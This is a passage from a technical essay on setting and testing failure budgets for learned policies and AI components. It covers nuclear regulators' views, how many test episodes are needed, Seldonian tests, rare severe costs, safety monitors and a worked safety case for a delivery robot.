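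This is a strong argument for diversity, but a weaker one for the particular number. American reviewers also push designers towards diverse backups, by assuming that the software fails. British safety cases separately need a failure probability for the software because they include a risk calculation. A cautious convention is better there than an optimistic guess, provided nobody mistakes it for a measurement. The danger is that designers come to think every class 1 system is entitled to claim one in 10,000, when the assessors at Sizewell B looked at the evidence and allowed only one in 1,000.

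### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They wrote that nobody yet has a way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. The paper sets out shared principles and is not formal guidance from any of the three regulators.

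Their point about testing needs a qualification, because the zero-failure formula does not depend on how complicated a system is inside. A run of 46,000 representative tests without a failure would support the same claim about a neural network as about any other program, if the network has stopped learning and acts only on demand. The difficulty is making the tests representative. Engineers can calculate how a few dozen pressures and temperatures will change when a pump stops, but a network that monitors machinery through a camera would need test footage with the right mix of lighting, dust, steam and faults, including some that nobody has filmed.

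CNSC, ONR and NRC therefore rely mainly on the design of the surrounding system. A conventional device can restrict the network's outputs to a safe range, or a simpler and more reliable system can take over if the network fails. The claim then depends on equipment that engineers know how to assess. The regulators also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, which will often mean not using AI.

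How much evidence the regulators would want depends on how serious a failure could be and how much time people have to catch it. An AI tool that helps design a safety system could introduce a dangerous error, but engineers can check its work before anyone builds the system. A network that controls a reactor directly may leave no time for a check, so either it must work or something else must protect the plant. The regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify where a failure could have very severe consequences. In other cases the benefit may clearly outweigh the risk, for instance if a robot handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box, reducing workers' radiation dose.

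AI can also reduce safety when it is used outside the safety system. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI tool recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. If this raised the number of demands on the protection system from one a year to three, the reactor would be left unprotected three times as often, even though the protection system had not changed.

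Work since then has added detail but few formal rules. In a paper on its approach to AI, ONR states that AI is subject to the same regulatory principles as any other technology. If inspectors apply the existing guide to a neural network in a safety system, the failure rate claimed for the network can therefore be no better than one in 10,000 demands. Even that claim would be hard to support, because static analysis of the code reveals little about what the network learned.

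In March 2026 ONR received a research report with a suggested framework for assessing such systems (ONR, 2026). It was one of two reports that the safety consultancy Adelard helped to prepare. Two months later, ONR announced the results of a project in which more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four possible uses of AI in the industry (ONR, 2026). The project's report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will assess any real application.

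A review described by Nuclear Engineering International found that the US NRC's guides on developing conventional safety-related software are also adequate for AI, although they may need complementary guidance. In an international project, regulators and companies tried out a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time, as reported in Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They concluded that being able to explain an AI system's outputs is not sufficient on its own where a failure would have serious consequences.

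## Setting and defending a budget on a learned policy

Aviation and nuclear regulators apply their limits to a finished system. With a learned policy, a safety limit often first appears as a setting in the training program. Developers still have to show that the finished policy meets that limit before they quote it as a property of the policy.

### The limit in training and the claim afterwards

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a budget $d$. If $R$ and $C$ are the total reward and cost of an episode, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

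$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

Many methods turn the budget into a penalty and maximise $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$. They raise $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lower it when the average falls below. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that this procedure searches for a good policy but does not guarantee that the final one is within budget.

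*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. The researchers trained policies for simulated robots, froze them, and ran each for 10,000 episodes. The cost of an episode is roughly the number of unsafe steps in it. The table shows two policies trained by the same method with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Measured average cost | Episodes costing more than 100 |
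|---|---|---|
| Running within a speed limit | 29.8 | None |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 29.3 | 2.1% |

Both averages are above the training limit and nearly equal, although only the second policy ever had an episode with a cost above 100. Tetteh and Fleming found an even wider gap between the average and the worst episodes. One standard method had an average cost of 19, below its budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

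A developer therefore has to say what the budget means. "The average cost is at most 25" and "at most one episode in 1,000 costs more than 25" are different claims and need different tests. They coincide only when every unsafe episode costs 1 and every safe one costs 0.

Training to a stricter limit than the one to be claimed is an obvious precaution, but a developer can't assume that it will provide a margin. It worked in Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, at least in single training runs. The worst tenth of episodes came within budget and the robots still ran well. It failed in a navigation task crowded with hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130.

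### What published evaluations support

Researchers usually evaluate a trained policy with far fewer episodes than GS and colleagues did. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, follow a common benchmark protocol of three training runs with 20 evaluation episodes each. They count a task as safe if the average cost is within the limit. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) reports no unsafe ending in 40 runs. Tetteh and Fleming used 100 episodes per policy. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, used ten episodes to choose the best saved version from each of ten training runs, then evaluated it on 1,000 fresh episodes. One of the more careful methods is the testing tool described in *ProbTest* (2025), which runs a policy 299 or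 2,995 times, depending on the failure probability it has to rule out.

The table shows the claim each number of episodes would support if none were unsafe. Some of these evaluations did find unsafe episodes, so the table does not list their actual results.

| Episodes | Used by | Upper bound on the chance of an unsafe episode, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Keswani and colleagues | 14% |
| 40 | *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* | 7% |
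| 100 | Tetteh and Fleming | 3% |
| 1,000 | Yun and colleagues | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | *ProbTest* | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | GS and colleagues | 0.03% |

An episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial, because its steps depend on each other. These numbers are adequate for comparing training methods, which is what most of the researchers wanted to do, but they are far from the budgets that a fleet of robots would need.

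*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows what happens when 100 episodes decide whether a robot skill, such as stacking bowls, is fit for use. To pass, a skill had to succeed at least 95 times with no safety aborts, such as pushing an object out of the work area. Twelve sets of trials reached 95 successes, and five of those failed on the safety rule alone. The rule is coarse, though, since a skill that aborts in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of passing. When the researchers retested four borderline cases on 300 new layouts, they concluded that one of the original verdicts was probably bad luck, and that in another case a rule of zero aborts could not settle the matter. (They give the bound for 100 clean episodes as 3.6% instead of 3.0% because they use a two-sided interval.)

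The number of training runs matters too if the claim is about a training method. Each run produces a different policy, so ten runs are ten trials of the method, however many episodes each policy completes. If all ten policies are safe, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe one, at 95% confidence. With three runs, the figure is 63%. A company that plans to retrain every month and rely on the method's past results should therefore count its training runs. A buyer of one frozen policy needs only that policy's test results.

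### One unsafe episode in a million

For a single frozen policy and a budget of one unsafe episode in a million, the zero-failure formula requires three million episodes without a failure. If each takes ten seconds to simulate, 1,000 machines can finish in under nine hours, so with a good enough simulator, the number of episodes need not be an obstacle.

Developers seldom have just one policy, however. Suppose they train 20 and run the three-million-episode test on each, planning to release one that passes. A policy whose true rate of unsafe episodes is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing. If all 20 have that rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

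To keep the overall chance of a mistake at 5%, the developers can divide it among the candidates, using a *Bonferroni correction*. Each of the 20 candidates then has a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, and since $-\ln 0.0025$ is 5.99, each needs six million clean episodes. The correction holds even if the candidates' results are linked, for example because they all ran in the same simulated streets. The number of episodes needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 500 saved versions from one training run, each needs 9.2 million.

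Choosing a policy first and testing it afterwards usually takes fewer episodes than testing every candidate in full. Running 20 candidates for six million episodes each takes 120 million episodes. If the developers instead pick a winner from a smaller set of trials and then run it for three million episodes, they need no correction, because the final test covers only one policy. The trials used for choosing cannot count towards the three million.

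If the winner fails, the developers will retrain and try again, and unlimited attempts would eventually let a bad policy through. They can plan for this by giving the first attempt half of the 5%, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, and the tests get only a little longer, with 3.7 million episodes for the first attempt, 4.4 million for the second and 5.1 million for the third.

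### Safety tests built into training

*Seldonian algorithms* build this separation between choosing and testing into the training procedure. The user defines unacceptable behaviour and a permitted probability $\delta$ of returning a solution that shows it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out an early form of the framework.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models. They first trained a separate model to score how harmful an answer is, and used its score as the cost. They then split their prompts into two sets. With the first, they trained a language model to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, so that it would probably pass the later test. With the second set, they calculated an upper bound on the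 average cost from $m$ answers:

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the sample, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the confidence level. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep their old model or collect more data.

The test needs few samples when costs do not vary much. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues set aside 4,000 prompts for it, which puts the 90% upper confidence bound only 0.02 standard deviations above the sample average. In another, they allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and got none in 30 repetitions of the whole procedure. That is just enough to support the 10% figure with 95% confidence, which requires at least 29 repetitions without a failure.

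This improves on training to a limit without checking that the policy meets it. But the test bounds only the harm model's score, so a kind of harm that the harm model overlooks does not count against the policy. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, though they acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has trained.

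Like a confidence level, $\delta$ describes how well the test catches bad policies, not what share of the policies that pass are bad. Suppose only five in 100 candidates are within budget and all five pass. If the other 95 are just over budget and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five of them also pass. About half of the policies that pass are then over budget, even though the test met its guarantee.

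### Rare, large costs

The upper bound above assumes the sample average is normally distributed. This is a good approximation when the sample is large and no single cost dominates, but safety costs often break this condition.

Suppose a delivery robot's developers assign a cost of 1 to scraping a wall and 1,000 to injuring someone, and set a budget of 0.015 for the average cost per episode. The robot scrapes a wall in one episode in 100 and injures someone in one in 100,000. Each adds 0.01 to the average, so the true average is 0.02 and the robot is over budget.

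The developers run 10,000 episodes. The chance that none of them includes an injury is $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or 90%. In that case they see about 100 scrapes, an average cost of about 0.010 and a standard error of 0.001. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.012, so the robot passes. A test that should pass an over-budget policy at most 5% of the time therefore passes this one about 90% of the time. The developers can't detect the problem from a sample without injuries, because they calculate the standard deviation from that same sample.

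Looking at the worst tenth of episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming recommend, helps with costs that are fairly common. It does not help with injuries this rare, because only one in 1,000 sets of 100 episodes would include an injury.

*Hoeffding's inequality* avoids the assumption about normality. It requires only that no episode can cost more than some maximum $B$, and gives the upper bound

$$\bar{C} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

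This bound requires a much longer test. With 10,000 episodes, GS and colleagues had to add 15 to every measured average, so they could conclude only that the policy with a measured average of 29.3 had a true average below about 44. If the delivery robot's observed average were 0.010, showing that its true average is within the budget of 0.015 would take 60 billion episodes.

Much of that length comes from how conservative the inequality is, but any valid method would need a long test. A robot with the same scrapes and an injury in slightly more than five episodes per million is over budget, and a test needs 600,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording at least one injury. If a test of $n$ episodes produces no costs of any kind, the average cost is at most $3B/n$ at 95% confidence, so demonstrating the budget takes about $3B/d$ episodes. The number of episodes needed therefore depends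 on the ratio of the largest possible cost, $B$, to the budget, $d$. With a maximum cost of 1,000 and a budget of 25, as in the benchmarks, 120 episodes at zero cost would be enough, but a budget of 0.015 would require 200,000.

A better solution is to give each severity its own budget. The developers could allow 0.012 for scrapes and 0.003 for injuries, which means at most three injuries in a million episodes. They can measure the scrapes directly. To have 95% confidence in both claims together, they can show each at 97.5% confidence, so the injury claim requires 1.2 million episodes without an injury.

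Separate budgets also prevent a policy from making up for injuries by scraping fewer walls, a trade few people would accept. The single budget of 0.015 permits 15 injuries per million episodes if the robot never scrapes a wall. Somebody chose to count an injury as 1,000 times as bad as a scrape, and raising that figure to 10,000 would change which policies pass, even though no robot would behave differently.

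### Adding a simple monitor

When testing cannot show that a learned policy meets its failure budget, the usual proposal is to add a simple conventional monitor that blocks dangerous commands, so that the policy itself does not have to be as reliable.

Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one such error in 10,000. Then a dangerous error gets through at most once in ten million hours, which looks as attractive as the result for redundant channels.

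The monitor's target is the difficult one. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one error in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 errors, all of them caught. The policy produces one every 1,000 hours, so collecting them takes 30 million hours. Testing the complete system directly for one failure in ten million hours also takes 30 million hours. The match is exact for any choice of numbers. If the policy errs at rate $\lambda$ and the monitor misses a fraction $q$ of the errors, the tester needs $3/q$ errors at $1/\lambda$ hours each:

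$$\frac{3}{q}\times\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{3}{\lambda q}$$

which is the length of the direct test for a system failure rate of $\lambda q$. A better policy doesn't help, because it supplies errors more slowly.

Other statistical methods change this only slightly. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) describes a way to set a warning system's threshold so that it misses at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of unsafe cases, using about $1.5/\epsilon$ unsafe examples. For one miss in 10,000, that means 15,000 errors, which would take 15 million hours to collect. The guarantee is also weaker because it holds on average over the sets of examples the tester might have collected, not with 95% confidence for the set actually collected.

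Counting all of a monitor's decisions, rather than only those made when there is danger, can make the monitor look much better than it is. In an illustrative log from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor in an automated car makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions and misses two dangers. That is one miss in 25,000 decisions, but most decisions involve no danger. If only 200 of them called for braking, the monitor missed one danger in 100.

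Testers can produce errors artificially and, by feeding the monitor one faulty command a minute, test it on 30,000 in three weeks. But the result applies only to the kinds of fault they thought of. If 1% of the policy's real errors are of a kind nobody injected, and the monitor misses all of them, it misses one error in 100, which is 100 times its target. Retraining makes this worse because, as Zhao and colleagues note, a new version of the learned software can fail in different ways, which changes the failures the monitor has to handle.

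The gain therefore has to come from knowing why the monitor works. Before each command, for example, Yun and colleagues' program predicts what would happen if a backup controller took over, and it allows only commands that leave a safe recovery possible. Part of the backup controller is learned, but nobody has to prove that part correct, because the program checks the controller's predicted path every time. The proof covers only a small region around a resting state and the simple controller that keeps the robot there. In simulation, the method kept a quadcopter safe in every evaluation episode.

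Here the safety claim does not rest on the 1,000 episodes per policy, which mainly check that the program does what the mathematics describes. It rests on the assumption that the robot moves exactly as the equations predict. A gust of wind or a worn motor would break that assumption. Still, this is a better position than before, because developers can compare predicted and actual movement during every minute of operation, whereas only a rare error tests whether a monitor catches errors. (A rare gust takes as long to encounter as any other rare event, so the problem does not vanish.)

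An approximate monitor does not bring the same benefit. In experiments reported in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a monitor that simulated the consequences of each action allowed no violations. One that relied on a learned estimate of the danger allowed some, though far fewer than the methods it was compared with.

An assessor can turn such reasoning into a number using Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a simple channel that may have no dangerous faults. If the assessor can justify a 1% probability that the monitor has any dangerous fault, the probability of an uncaught error is at most one in 100,000 per hour. The assessor could defend this figure, which is 100 times better than the policy alone but 100 times worse than the original hope.

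### Writing the claim down

A safety case for a learned policy brings these pieces together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover autonomous systems with learned parts and provide the structure of the argument, which developers fill in with their own evidence.

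The templates consist of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to support directly, so the developer breaks it down until each claim is specific enough to check. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. A developer who lists a defeater must either answer it or lower their confidence in the claim.

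For the delivery robot, the first step is to choose **a budget that testing can support**. The company's robots complete 10,000 episodes a day with attendants watching. If the company freezes the policy for 30 days and nothing goes wrong, it will have 300,000 clean episodes, enough to claim at most one unsafe episode in 100,000. The policy should be considerably safer than that, or it will probably fail the test. Frequent retraining also limits the budget. A company that retrains every week gets at most 70,000 episodes per version, enough to claim at most one unsafe episode in 23,000, unless it has good grounds for counting evidence from older versions.

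Next, the company has to **name the evidence for any stricter limit**. Suppose its insurer wants at most one unsafe episode in a million. The robot has a monitor that brakes when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within stopping distance. The company could use code analysis and braking tests to support the modest claim that the monitor misses no more than one impending collision in ten. During the 30-day test, it would count every collision that the monitor had to prevent as a failure of the policy.

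This supports the stricter claim for collisions, but not for all unsafe episodes. The monitor does not stop a robot from parking in front of a fire exit. The clean test bounds only the total rate of unsafe episodes, so blocked exits alone could account for the full one in 100,000. The company should therefore claim one in a million for collisions and one in 100,000 for unsafe episodes of any kind, and tell the insurer that it cannot yet support the stricter figure overall.

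**Restricting the operating conditions** may help. The icy ramps described earlier cause one failure in 100,000 episodes, which would use up the whole budget. A rule that keeps robots indoors when a ramp may be icy removes nearly all of that risk, even if the check for ice fails one time in 100. Testers can establish that reliability with little testing, by taking the sensor to 300 icy ramps, because they know where to find ice but not where to find the policy's unknown errors.

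Experiments confirm that performance depends heavily on conditions. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 41 with one hazard, 82 with four and 177 with eight. These figures come from single training runs, however, and the result with two hazards did not fit the pattern. GS and colleagues found that a policy that failed in 2.9% of episodes with perfect sensors failed in 39% with moderate sensor noise. With noise, it usually failed by not reaching its goal, which their test counts as a failure so that a policy cannot pass by doing nothing. They certify a policy only for the noise levels at which it passed.

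The main part of the robot's case might then look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one episode in 100,000 is unsafe | 300,000 clean episodes with one frozen policy | Attendants watched for collisions and overlooked blocked exits |
| At most one episode in a million ends in a collision | The same test, plus analysis and braking tests of the monitor | The scanner cannot detect glass doors |
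| Robots stay off icy ramps | A temperature rule and 300 trials on ice | A leaking cold store puts ice on a ramp in summer |

Finally, the case should **list what voids the claim**. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that a test without collisions supports a claim only about the version, scenarios, environment, controller and amount of exposure tested. Any change to the network's weights, whether from retraining the network or compressing it to fit a cheaper chip, therefore voids the robot's first two claims until the company has tested the new version or justified carrying over the old evidence. A new camera, a change to the monitor's braking distance or a contract in a hillier city also changes something that the evidence depended on.

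Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate template for changes, which requires the developer to argue that each agreed change is adequate, that engineers implement and deploy it correctly, and that the arrangements for making changes are sound. For the robot, this would mean deciding before release which changes need the full 30-day test and who may approve the rest.

The company should also decide in advance which results in service would contradict the claim. If the true rate were one unsafe episode in 100,000, the chance of two or more in the first 30,000 episodes, or three days of service, would be less than 4%. A second unsafe episode in that period is therefore a good reason to withdraw the claim and stop the robots while engineers find the cause.
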